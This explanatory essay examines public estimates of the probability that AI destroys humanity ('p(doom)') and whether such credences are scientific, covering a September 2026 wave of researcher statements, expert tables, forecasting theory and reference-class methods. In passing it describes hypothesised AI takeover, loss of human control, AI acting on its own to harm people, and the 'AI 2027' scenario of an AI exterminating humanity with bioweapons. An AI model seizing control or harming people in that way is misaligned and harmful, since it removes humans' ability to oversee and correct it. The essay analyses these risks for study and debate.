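# Expert estimates of extinction risk from AI, and the dispute over whether they are scientific

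## What the estimates say and what the words mean

For several years, people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) have publicly estimated how likely it is to destroy humanity. Such an estimate is informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". It is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability, because there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. The best-known figures range from 0% to 99.99%. Some of that spread reflects disagreement about AI, but a good deal of it comes from people answering different questions. "Doom" may mean extinction or something milder, the deadline may be 2030 or there may be none, and the speaker may or may not be assuming that someone builds superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly everything).

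### The September 2026 episode

These numbers reached a mass audience in September 2026. On September 8 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent three years there and at its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. In a thread on X, which Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reprinted, Coxon accused both companies of gambling with people's lives and wrote that those who build AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), replied that Coxon was right and wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that the risk from present models is low and that he worries about superintelligence arising once AI systems improve their own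 successors. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* pointed out that the figure was his own, not an official estimate by Anthropic.

Coxon gave no probability at all. He reported what other people believe to be possible, with a deadline around 2030. Hubinger gave a personal credence over ten years, so until September 2036. Reporters ran the two together almost at once:

- Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, restated Hubinger's figure as a greater than 10% chance by 2030.
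- Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* has Coxon's deadline wrong in the headline and right in the text. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber also turned his "end of the decade" into ten years.
- The Chinese news site behind ifeng's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) credited the 10% to Coxon.
- Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, attached a condition, "without proper safeguards", that Hubinger had not stated.

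The slip over dates is not a small one. If the risk were the same in every year, a 10% chance over ten years would put only about 4% before the end of 2030. (Hubinger presumably doesn't think it is the same in every year, since he is worried about systems that do not exist yet. That is one more reason to keep the dates apart.)

Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon's post had drawn over 150 million views by September 10. Other lab employees joined in, mostly without giving numbers. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that AI could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" within the next few years, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said in a reply quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that he did not know what probability to put on "literal extinction" but saw many ways for AI to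 go badly. Some observers thought the affair was marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, though Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left before any of his equity vested.

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI. The heads of OpenAI and Google's AI division backed him, but President Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, did not. Hindustan Times' *‘0 per cent chance’* reported that Huang put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at zero.

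The polling firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults for Politico from September 13 to 15. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, while 48% wanted a pause in development and 31% did not. The answers were in words instead of percentages, and Hubinger's 10% could count as either "moderate" or "significant". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll taken a few days later, in which most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop AI completely. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* showed that between 2023 and 2026 the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

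### The public estimates

Two Axios articles from the same week, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* and *Here's how AI could kill us all*, collect most of the figures people quote. Few of these figures have a date, and several lack a defined outcome.

| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Deadline | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years | Hindustan Times |
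| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer | 10–20% | human extinction | not stated | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | not stated | Axios |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX and Tesla | around 20% | "p(doom)", undefined | not stated | Axios |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "p(doom)", undefined | not stated | Axios |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | no number; "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "p(doom)", undefined | not stated | Axios |
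| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | 0% | end of the world | 2030 | Hindustan Times |

Even the numbers are unstable. Shendruk's list puts Musk at 10–30% and Amodei at 10–25%. Axios also gives 10–25%, but for a "catastrophic outcome".

Hinton is probably the most quoted of these people, and he has attached nearly the same number to several outcomes. In 2025 he gave a 10–20% chance that AI systems will "take over", and called it a "wild guess", according to Fortune. On the BBC's Newsnight in September 2026, he was asked whether AI would kill all humans, potentially within a decade. He replied that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" and that 1% would be very foolish, but that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* Later that month he gave 10–20% for "catastrophic harm" in an interview, according to NDTV Profit's *Godfather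 Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*. By October, in the Guardian, he was giving it for human extinction over the coming decades. Taken literally, equal figures for takeover and extinction would mean that a takeover is certain to kill everyone. It seems likelier that Hinton has one rough number for AI going terribly wrong and uses it for whichever outcome he is asked about.

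He more or less concedes this. He told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is giving "their gut feeling". DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) summarizes his Guardian interview, in which he denied that he was predicting anything. He said he uses the number to convey that the risk is serious, and compared it to a car with a 10% chance of rolling over, which nobody would get into. If that is the number's purpose, it would be silly to argue over 10% versus 20%, but the difference between 10% and 1% still matters because Hinton rejects the lower figure outright.

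Hinton's timeline has changed much more than his percentage. According to ifeng, he used to think the catastrophe might come in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now in ten or fewer. A 10% risk is about 0.2% a year over fifty years and about 1% a year over ten. An unchanged 10% may therefore mean a fivefold increase in his estimate of the annual risk, if the period it covers shrank along with his timeline. Hinton has not said whether it did.

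Experts can also warn about the risk without giving a number. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a 22-word statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reported that over 350 researchers, engineers and executives signed it, among them Hinton and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign the statement as honestly as someone who puts it at 90%. The signatures are evidence that many experts take the risk seriously, but they don't show how large each signer thinks it is.

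### Extinction, catastrophe and loss of control

AI extinction means that AI kills all humans. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large forecasting exercise that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, extinction also included a fall in the population below 5,000. An AI catastrophe there meant that AI caused the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. That would be worse than any war in history, but humanity could survive it. Loss of control means that AI systems take over decisions about the future. They could do this without killing most people, but some researchers still count it as doom because nobody could reverse it.

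A set of estimates from April 2023 shows how far these can come apart in one person's mind. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, gave them in *what’s the probability of a really bad outcome from AI?* (2023). He put 22% on an AI takeover, 20% on most humans dying, and 46% on humanity having "irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of building powerful AI. The numbers fit together as follows:

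- The 20% for most humans dying consists of 11 points for deaths in a takeover and 9 points for deaths from other causes, such as a more destructive war.
- Half of the takeover probability (11 points of 22) therefore leaves most people alive.
- The 46% is the 22% for takeover, plus the 9 points for other mass death, plus 15 points for everything else, such as a permanent dystopia.

A journalist could report Christiano's p(doom) as 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on which outcome counts as doom. None of these is his probability of literal extinction, because some people could survive even if "most humans" died.

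### Deadlines and conditions

The forecast probability of an event "by" some date can't fall as the date gets later, since the later deadline includes the earlier one. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) gives an example from the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems make the forecasts. They put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Different deadlines are also why Huang and Hinton contradict each other less than the headlines suggest. A person who expects superintelligence in the 2040s could see almost no chance of extinction before 2030 and a 15% chance in the decades after. That is still different from Huang's literal zero, which leaves no room for being wrong. Christiano's ten years begin when someone builds powerful AI, so turning his figure into a calendar date requires a second forecast of when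 that will happen.

Some of the starkest warnings are conditional, meaning that they give the chance of one event if another happens first. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone, a claim that IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* sets out. Someone who accepts this claim could still have a low p(doom) if they expect governments to ban the technology. Yudkowsky evidently does not expect a ban, as Shendruk lists him at over 95%. Hubinger's statement is unconditional, so it already includes whatever chance he sees that superintelligence does not arrive within the ten years.

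The other condition is what people do about the danger. In September 2026 Christiano wrote that he expected humans to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence "without more robust alignment". His forecast applies if safety work falls short, and it doesn't include how likely he thinks that is. Forecasts without a stated condition also depend on how people respond to the danger, though forecasters usually leave that assumption unstated. A reader commenting on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* argued that some optimistic forecasters must already be assuming that governments will ban or curb the technology. If so, it would be a mistake to cite their forecasts as evidence that regulation is unnecessary. Forecasters who give high estimates may likewise be assuming that nobody will react to the warning.

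### One person, three numbers

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a one in three chance that someone builds superintelligence in the next ten years. If that happens, she puts 30% on humans losing control of it within the same period, and she sees no other way for AI to take control. If humans do lose control, she puts 20% on everyone dying before the ten years are up. Her answers are then:

- Loss of control within ten years, if someone builds superintelligence: 30%.
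- Loss of control within ten years, with no condition: 1/3 × 30% = 10%.
- AI extinction within ten years, with no condition: 10% × 20% = 2%.

Three interviewers could each report one of these as her p(doom), and she would not have changed her mind between interviews.

The 30% is an average over what people might do. Perhaps she thinks the risk is 15% if companies and governments make a serious safety effort and 60% if they make none, and she thinks there is a two-thirds chance of a serious effort. Her average is then 2/3 × 15% + 1/3 × 60% = 30%. She could also truthfully answer 60% if asked about the risk with no safety effort. A longer deadline changes the figures too. If she thinks there is a 90% chance of superintelligence by 2100 and keeps the 30%, her unconditional estimate for loss of control by that date is 27%.

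### Judging and combining credences

Once the question is fixed, the usual test of a person's numbers is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance will happen. Checking this takes many forecasts. Humanity's survival to September 2036 would not alone show that Hubinger was wrong, because someone who says 10% also gives survival a 90% chance.

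A superforecaster is someone with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolve within a year or so. The term comes from the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Harford writes that Tetlock dealt with vague predictions by tying each forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford calls waiting "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is human extinction.

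Reports on groups of forecasters usually give the median, which is the middle answer when the answers are ranked. They less often give the mean, which is the sum of the answers divided by the number of answers. For extinction estimates, the two can be far apart. If five people answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 90%, the median is 5% and the mean is about 21%. If the most worried person then lowers their answer from 90% to 11%, the mean falls to about 5% while the median stays at 5%.

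## What critics mean by "unscientific"

Critics have called these credences guesswork, science fiction and, in Shendruk's phrase, "a hunch with a percent sign". The usual shorthand is that the numbers are unscientific. That word covers at least four complaints, and an answer to one of them is often no answer to the others:

- Nobody could ever show the claim to be false. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, a review of 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, write that such scenarios lack "verifiability or falsifiability".
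- The event is one of a kind, so it has no probability. The Spectator likened putting numbers on one-off catastrophes to "blindfold darts", and Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls the risk "completely unquantifiable".
- No validated method produced the number. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that the figures don't come from "actual data, a model, or observations". Jake Gold is a software engineer who builds AI infrastructure.
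- The scenario behind the number rests on assumptions that nobody has established. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker complained of "one dubious assumption after another" in a passage that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023).

In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball is dismayed at how little journalists asked about the "provenance" of Coxon's and Hubinger's claims, which is close to Gold's complaint. But he also thinks the probabilities are beside the point and that the real counter-argument concerns how the AI industry has framed the debate.

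### Falsifiability

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that a theory is scientific only if some observation could prove it wrong. A black swan, for example, would disprove "All swans are white." Popper recognized that probability statements, strictly speaking, rule out no observation, since even a fair coin can land heads a hundred times in a row. He therefore proposed a methodological rule that scientists should treat a hypothesis as refuted when the results would be extremely improbable if it were true. The rule works for coins because anyone can keep tossing them, but it is hard to apply to human extinction, which can happen only once.

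"AI will kill everyone by 2100" is falsifiable, since people being alive in 2101 would refute it. If it were true, nobody would be left to confirm it, although the tournament's definition of extinction, a population below 5,000, could leave survivors to do so. "There is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2100" is a different kind of claim because it is compatible with both outcomes.

Some unqualified predictions of doom have failed. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that population growth would crush humanity on Friday, November 13, 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong*, researchers marked the day with a conference in Vienna.

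Survival says far less about a 5% estimate. Suppose someone has equal trust in two forecasters, one who gives AI extinction by 2100 a 5% chance and one who gives it 0.1%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, says to multiply the trust in each forecaster by the probability they gave to what actually happened, and then rescale so that the total is 100%. If humanity survives, the trust in the first forecaster becomes:

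(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.999) ≈ 0.49

So odds of 50 to 50 become about 49 to 51. Humanity would have to survive about 60 such periods before the second forecaster was 20 times as credible as the first. Extinction would favor the first forecaster by 50 to 1, but no one would be alive to use that evidence.

Humanity's survival past a predicted date is much stronger evidence against a high estimate of extinction risk than against a low one. According to Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell in 1963 put the odds at three to one against humanity surviving the century, because of nuclear weapons. That implies a 75% risk of extinction. A reader who trusted Russell and a rival estimate of 5% equally in 1963 should have lowered their trust in Russell from 50% to about 21% by the year 2000. If Russell had said 95%, it should have dropped to 5%. The complaint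 about falsifiability is therefore nearly right about Hubinger's 10%, but much weaker against Yudkowsky's figure of over 95%, provided he attaches a date to it.

Reason lists Russell among a long line of mistaken doomsayers, and Shendruk observes that religions have been wrong about the end of the world every time. A list of failed extinction forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone alive to compile it would find only failures, even if some of the risks had been large. The biologist Paul Ehrlich's forecast that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s is a fairer example from the same list, because many people would have survived to record it if it had come true.

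People can also test the premises of an extinction claim without waiting for the outcome. In 1942 scientists on what became the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* describes how Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reactions could release energy faster than the air would lose it, and found that they could not. Nobody would have survived an explosion that confirmed the hypothesis, but physicists could still test it by calculation. For AI, Harford suggests looking at smaller harms. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook also forecasts disasters as small as the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds, which observers can count and may be able to use to judge the risk of larger ones.

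### Probabilities for events that happen once

Whether a one-off event can have a probability depends on the definition of probability. On the frequency account, a probability is the share of cases in a long series in which something happens. Richard von Mises, who developed this view in the 1920s, accepted that it gives a probability of dying this year to a large group of similar people but not to any one person in it. Anyone who rejects p(doom) on these grounds should also reject a 60% chance that a given candidate wins the next election, which most critics don't want to do.

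The subjective account treats probability as a measure of belief. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey worked it out in 1926, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti did so independently soon afterwards. Both tied belief to betting. For example, someone who is 10% confident that an event will happen should pay up to 10 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does.

Bets also explain why credences should follow the rules of probability. Suppose a woman gives extinction by 2100 a 10% chance and survival a 95% chance. She should then be willing to pay 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct by 2100, and 95 cents for one that pays $1 if it survives. If she buys both, she spends $1.05 and gets back $1, so she loses five cents whatever happens. Credences are coherent if no set of bets priced according to them guarantees a loss.

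Explaining probabilities as betting odds has an obvious problem when the event is extinction, because the winner can't collect. A person should pay nothing for a bet that pays out only if the world ends, whether they put the chance at 50% or 0.1%. This was presumably the joke when the physicist Enrico Fermi offered colleagues bets on whether the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, a wager that The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* calls "mischievous".

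To get around this, the doubter can pay the worrier $100 now, and she repays a larger sum in ten years if humanity is still here. If she discounts money at 5% a year and puts the risk at 10%, she breaks even by repaying about $181. But someone who sees no risk and discounts money at 6.1% a year breaks even at the same sum. Few people know their own discount rate that precisely, so a deal like this can't really show whether someone puts the risk at 10% or zero.

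Ramsey and de Finetti's argument still holds despite the problem, because people can imagine the bets or apply the same rules to choices that don't involve money. But it only requires a person's probabilities to be coherent, meaning that they don't contradict each other. Someone who gives extinction 10% and survival 90% is coherent, as is someone who says 0.001% and 99.999%, or someone who agrees with Yampolskiy and says 99.99% and 0.01%. Coherence doesn't show that any of these estimates is accurate or give anyone else a reason to adopt it.

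### Two defenses of the practice

Molly Hickman defended probabilities for unique events in a reply to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Hickman is a forecaster who has worked for the Forecasting Research Institute and for Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. She argues that people make claims about the future anyway, and that words such as "negligible" mean very different things to different readers. She points to an old exercise in which 23 NATO officers gave the probability they thought various phrases expressed.

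Her best example is the war in Ukraine. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The forecasters' combined estimate was 34% on December 15, 45% on January 28 and 70% on February 11. Meanwhile, *Foreign Policy* reported that an attack was unlikely, President Biden called it a distinct possibility, and Al Jazeera ran a piece saying it wouldn't happen. Russia invaded on February 24. The war was as unique as any historical event, and the rising estimate was more useful than the contradictory headlines. Readers could also check how Metaculus had done on many earlier questions, but there is no such record for forecasts of human extinction.

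Hickman also argues that numbers show where people disagree. She imagines one person who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. Both would raise their estimates if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, would go up to one in a thousand. The second would go up only to 10.2%, because they already thought the attack was 80% likely.

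The example works even better than Hickman intended, because the first person's estimates contradict each other. A 1% chance of the attack, times a one in a thousand risk after it, already gives a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the total this person started with. Someone who had only said "very unlikely" would never have found the mistake.

*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, responds to a different objection, that giving a number implies more knowledge than the forecaster has. Alexander asks for the chance of heads from a fair coin, from a coin biased in an unknown direction, and from an unspecified process whose two outcomes have been randomly labeled heads and tails. The answer is 50% each time, although the person answering knows a lot about the first case and almost nothing about the last. In his view, a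 probability expresses what someone expects, not how much they know.

This seems right, but it also supports an important part of the critics' case. Ten heads in a row should barely change a 50% estimate for a coin known to be fair, but should change it a lot for the unknown process. A bare "10%" for AI extinction doesn't show how much new evidence should change it. Forecasters could show this by giving a range, or by saying what evidence would change their estimate and by how much, but they mostly don't.

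The economist Frank Knight made a related distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases where people can calculate the odds, as with dice, or get them from records, as fire insurers do, and "uncertainty" for situations too unlike any others to sort into a class. Knight recognized that business owners regularly form estimates under uncertainty and act on them, but he denied that those estimates have the standing of an insurer's odds. P(doom) is an estimate under uncertainty in Knight's sense. That is a good reason not to treat it like an insurance table, but it doesn't show whether the number is too high or too low.

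### Missing methods and unproved assumptions

Neither defense does much to answer the complaint about method. Gold accepts that subjective probabilities can be useful for comparing and updating beliefs. But he objects that non-technical people who hear "10%" from a senior safety researcher assume it is an expert estimate in the ordinary sense. Epidemiologists arguing about COVID had earlier outbreaks to compare and biological mechanisms they had already tested, and nobody has anything like that for extinction from AI.

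Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, make the same point with an example about aliens. If they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years, everyone would ask to see the evidence. Most probabilities people meet in public life come from some grounded method, so people extend the same trust to numbers that are only guesses. Bareis and colleagues likewise think that numerical estimates carry an "aura of perceived objectivity" and turn the people who state them into experts. Narayanan and Kapoor object specifically to forecasts of existential risk from AI, not to quantified forecasts in general. Narayanan advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute's recurring survey about AI, and calls it extremely valuable.

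Critics describe the numbers correctly, and hardly anyone who gives an estimate denies it. Hinton calls his own a gut feeling. The open questions are whether a better method is possible and what a government should do with such estimates in the meantime.

The complaint about assumptions is stronger against some arguments than others. Bareis and colleagues searched two academic databases in September 2024, found 233 entries and narrowed them to 81 papers, each read by at least two of the three reviewers. They found that many authors take it for granted that AI will become conscious or self-aware, and that almost none discuss the chips, money and political conditions that AI development depends on. That is a fair criticism of those papers, but it has less bearing on Hubinger or Christiano, because the review deliberately left out blogs and books, where the reviewers note that most of this debate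 takes place.

A forecast can be scientific even if its premises are unproved. Climate scientists, for example, have to assume something about future emissions. But doubtful premises should lower the estimate. If a disaster requires five steps and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the total probability is about 33%. At 50% each, it is about 3%. Pinker's complaint about one dubious assumption after another is therefore an argument, and perhaps a good one, for a smaller p(doom), but not for refusing to estimate one. Optimists also rely on unproved premises, for example that AI will stop improving before it becomes dangerous, or that people will keep control of it if it doesn't.

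### Alexander and Pinker, autumn 2026

In September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate on AI risk. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that such debates are a spectator sport. He said he saw the value of bets but thought they should be about verifiable predictions, and he stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous".

Alexander's reply focused on Pinker's verifiable predictions. He listed three occasions when, by his account, Pinker had doubted that language models would get much better: in 2019, around the time of GPT-2; in 2022, when models failed at sums such as adding one trophy to two; and in 2023, when Pinker wrote "I doubt it will improve exponentially". GPT-4 could do the sums, and by the time Alexander wrote, an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Alexander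 concluded that people should expect each generation of models to beat the last, and that nobody has a compelling argument for where the improvement will stop. To counter Pinker's claim that intelligence isn't a single quantity you can extrapolate, he cited research in which one general factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' benchmark scores.

Pinker had already conceded part of this. In September, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程* that he admitted having underestimated how capable language models would become. His record counts against his judgment of what AI will be able to do, and every high p(doom) depends on very capable AI. But it is much weaker evidence about his judgment of whether capable AI would kill everyone, because none of his predictions that can be checked so far addressed that question.

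On November 23, Pinker applied the same test to Alexander in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). The essay opens with "AI 2027", a scenario Alexander co-wrote in 2025. In one of its endings, an AI exterminates humanity with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker treats this as a dated forecast and notes that its authors called 2027 their most likely year, which was then about six weeks away. But 2027 can't be their date for extinction, because the killing happens three years later in the passage he quotes.

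Pinker's criticism is stronger when applied to Alexander's own odds of extinction, which Alexander puts between one in five and one in three. Alexander has attached no date to them, so if everyone is alive and well in 2031, that will refute the story in "AI 2027" but barely count against his estimate. Hubinger, by contrast, named a decade. Pinker calls such odds "moods with decimal points", a phrase quoted in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard of the dispute.

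A few days before Pinker's essay came out, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on other kinds. The same caution would apply to human forecasters and extinction. Neither man has proposed a bet that would settle the larger question, and it is hard to imagine one. In his latest comment on the exchange, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 462*, Alexander wrote that he didn't feel the two had made progress, though he allowed that this might be his own bias.

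### An asteroid, a nuclear war and an alien landing

A good way to test the four complaints is to apply them to estimates for other alarming events. If a complaint also applies to an estimate that everyone accepts, it can't be what is wrong with p(doom).

| Complaint | Asteroid kills everyone by 2100 | Nuclear war by 2100 | Aliens land within ten years | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
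| Nobody could falsify the probability | applies | applies to low estimates | does not apply to an 80% estimate | applies to low estimates |
| The event is unique | no human precedent, but a long record of impacts | one war with nuclear weapons, no nuclear exchange | no precedent | no precedent |
| No validated method | does not apply | mostly applies | applies | applies |
| Unproved assumptions | few | some | nearly all | several, in dispute |

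An asteroid the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs hits Earth roughly once in 100 million years, so the chance of one hitting before 2100 is less than one in a million. Astronomers can justify that estimate because they have counted craters, tracked orbits and tested the physics. The complaints about falsifiability and uniqueness would still rule it out, because humanity's survival to 2100 would not show whether it was right, and no asteroid has ever exterminated humans.

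The alien forecast has the opposite problem. It gives an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, which is highly testable, and someone could believe it without contradicting themselves. But nothing supports it, so it is worthless. Testability and coherence are therefore not enough to make a forecast useful.

Nuclear war is the most instructive of the three. Hickman cites the nuclear policy expert James Acton, who compared forecasting nuclear use to predicting a modern US election using only the results from before 1804. The only data are one war and several close calls, and there is no validated model for turning them into a probability. Few people conclude that the risk is imaginary or that experts should stop discussing its size. Most people treat the estimates as rough judgments and argue about the reasons behind them. AI extinction falls somewhere between nuclear war and the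 aliens, because the technology exists and researchers can study how it misbehaves, but nobody has yet built the superintelligence that most of the scenarios require.

The complaint about method therefore holds, and if any of these objections justifies the word "unscientific", it is this one. The complaint about assumptions holds against particular estimates when a critic can name the weak premise. The objection that the event is unique fails unless the critic also rejects election odds, although Knight was right that some numbers have a much weaker basis than others. Falsifiability is a good objection to estimates with no date or no defined outcome. For other estimates, it is mainly a warning that nobody will be able to score the low ones. None of this favors the optimists, since Huang's 0% didn't come from a validated method either.

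## Can a probability of AI extinction be derived from data or a model?

If p(doom) lacks a validated method, the obvious remedy is to look for one. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody has found one and doubt that anyone soon will. They made the case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) and republished it in October 2026, adding in a new preface that the estimates had become no more rigorous in the meantime. Their argument has four premises:

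1. A forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways: by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by personal judgment.
2. Induction fails for AI extinction because there is no reference class, meaning no set of past cases from which to estimate the frequency of the new one.
3. Deduction fails because nobody has a theory that yields the probability.
4. Judgment can't replace the other two, because it needs an inductive or deductive basis of its own.

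If all four premises are true, nobody can justify a probability of AI extinction to a skeptic. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good track record would not help, for reasons related to scoring forecasts of rare events. The first premise seems right if forecasters may combine the three routes, as astronomers combine the first two to estimate the risk from asteroids.

### Induction and the choice of reference class

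An insurer estimates a driver's risk of crashing from the records of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that using a different dataset might change the estimate by about 20%, which insurers can tolerate. They accept that no event has a single correct reference class, and that car accidents and AI extinction differ only in degree. They consider past experience an excellent guide to coin tosses, a good one to car accidents, a shakier one to geopolitics and a far weaker one to AI extinction.

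Tetlock argues that an event that seems unique can still belong to broader classes of events. No country had ever left the eurozone as of 2015, but a Greek exit would also have been a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement and a forced currency conversion. He thinks the same reasoning applies even to the collapse of the Soviet Union. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such events are still far less unusual than extinction from AI. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for it, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether superintelligence is coming or whether humans would lose control of it.

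Tetlock is right that some reference class always exists, but AI extinction has many, and they give vastly different estimates. Freitas-Groff (2023) collected them in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, which he believed was the first attempt of its kind, to find a starting estimate of the chance that superhuman AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do more or less any mental work) would exterminate humanity within fifty years. The averages here are weighted by how informative he thought each measure was.

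| Reference class | What Freitas-Groff measured | Average | Highest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats | odds of human extinction from asteroids, supernovae, biological attacks and others | 0.005% | 0.06% |
| Existing AI systems | recorded incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0.07% | 0.1% |
| Consumer products | serious defects in cars, drugs and meat | 2.3% | 58.5% |
| Threatening inventions | extinctions so far (none), adjusted for the small sample | 3.9% | 6.3% |
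| Newly intelligent species | other species they drove to extinction | 6.7% | 67% |

The highest average is more than 1,000 times the lowest. Even within a single row, the same fossil evidence gives different risks depending on the reference class. About half of all species of large animals died out shortly after humans reached them, so the risk is about 50% if the reference class is the arrival of humans. But humans are the only one of the eight living great ape species to have caused such extinctions, so the risk is about 6% for the arrival of a great ape. For the arrival of a primate, of which there are about 450 species, it is about 0.1%.

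Inventions pose a different problem, since none of them has wiped out humanity and the raw frequency is zero. Freitas-Groff uses a standard starting assumption that works as if he had already seen half an extinction and half a survival. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimate for the next one is:

0.5 / (*n* + 1)

The calculation uses no facts about AI. It gives 5% when he sorts inventions into broad categories (*n* = 9) and 0.6% when he counts them one by one (*n* ≈ 80). Another common assumption, which adds one imaginary extinction and one imaginary survival to the record, gives 1 / (*n* + 2), or 9% for the same nine categories.

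The industrial revolution is even less useful for estimating extinction risk, because the human population grew during it. It is good evidence that technology can transform the world, and Freitas-Groff estimates that a major invention has about a 14% chance of doing so. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, a post on the blog Bounded Regret, counts 11 events that killed 1% of the world's population within a decade. To estimate the chance of extinction from that count, someone has to assume how much rarer larger disasters are.

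Freitas-Groff's overall range for extinction by 2070 runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He acknowledges the objection that this is "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits it. He replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that people can at least see which ones a high or low estimate depends on. A high estimate has to rely on what humans did to other animals. This helps clarify the debate, but a range that includes both Hinton's 10% and an estimate a thousand times lower will not persuade a skeptic. The second premise therefore survives in a weaker form, which is that reference classes exist but none yields a number both sides would have to accept.

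### What asteroids have that AI lacks

Deduction can give a probability without any past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is Sherlock Holmes, who says his chance of catching a suspect is exactly two-thirds. He can be exact because he has deduced that the suspect is hunting for a jewel inside one of six busts of Napoleon, and that everything else about the suspect's behavior is predictable.

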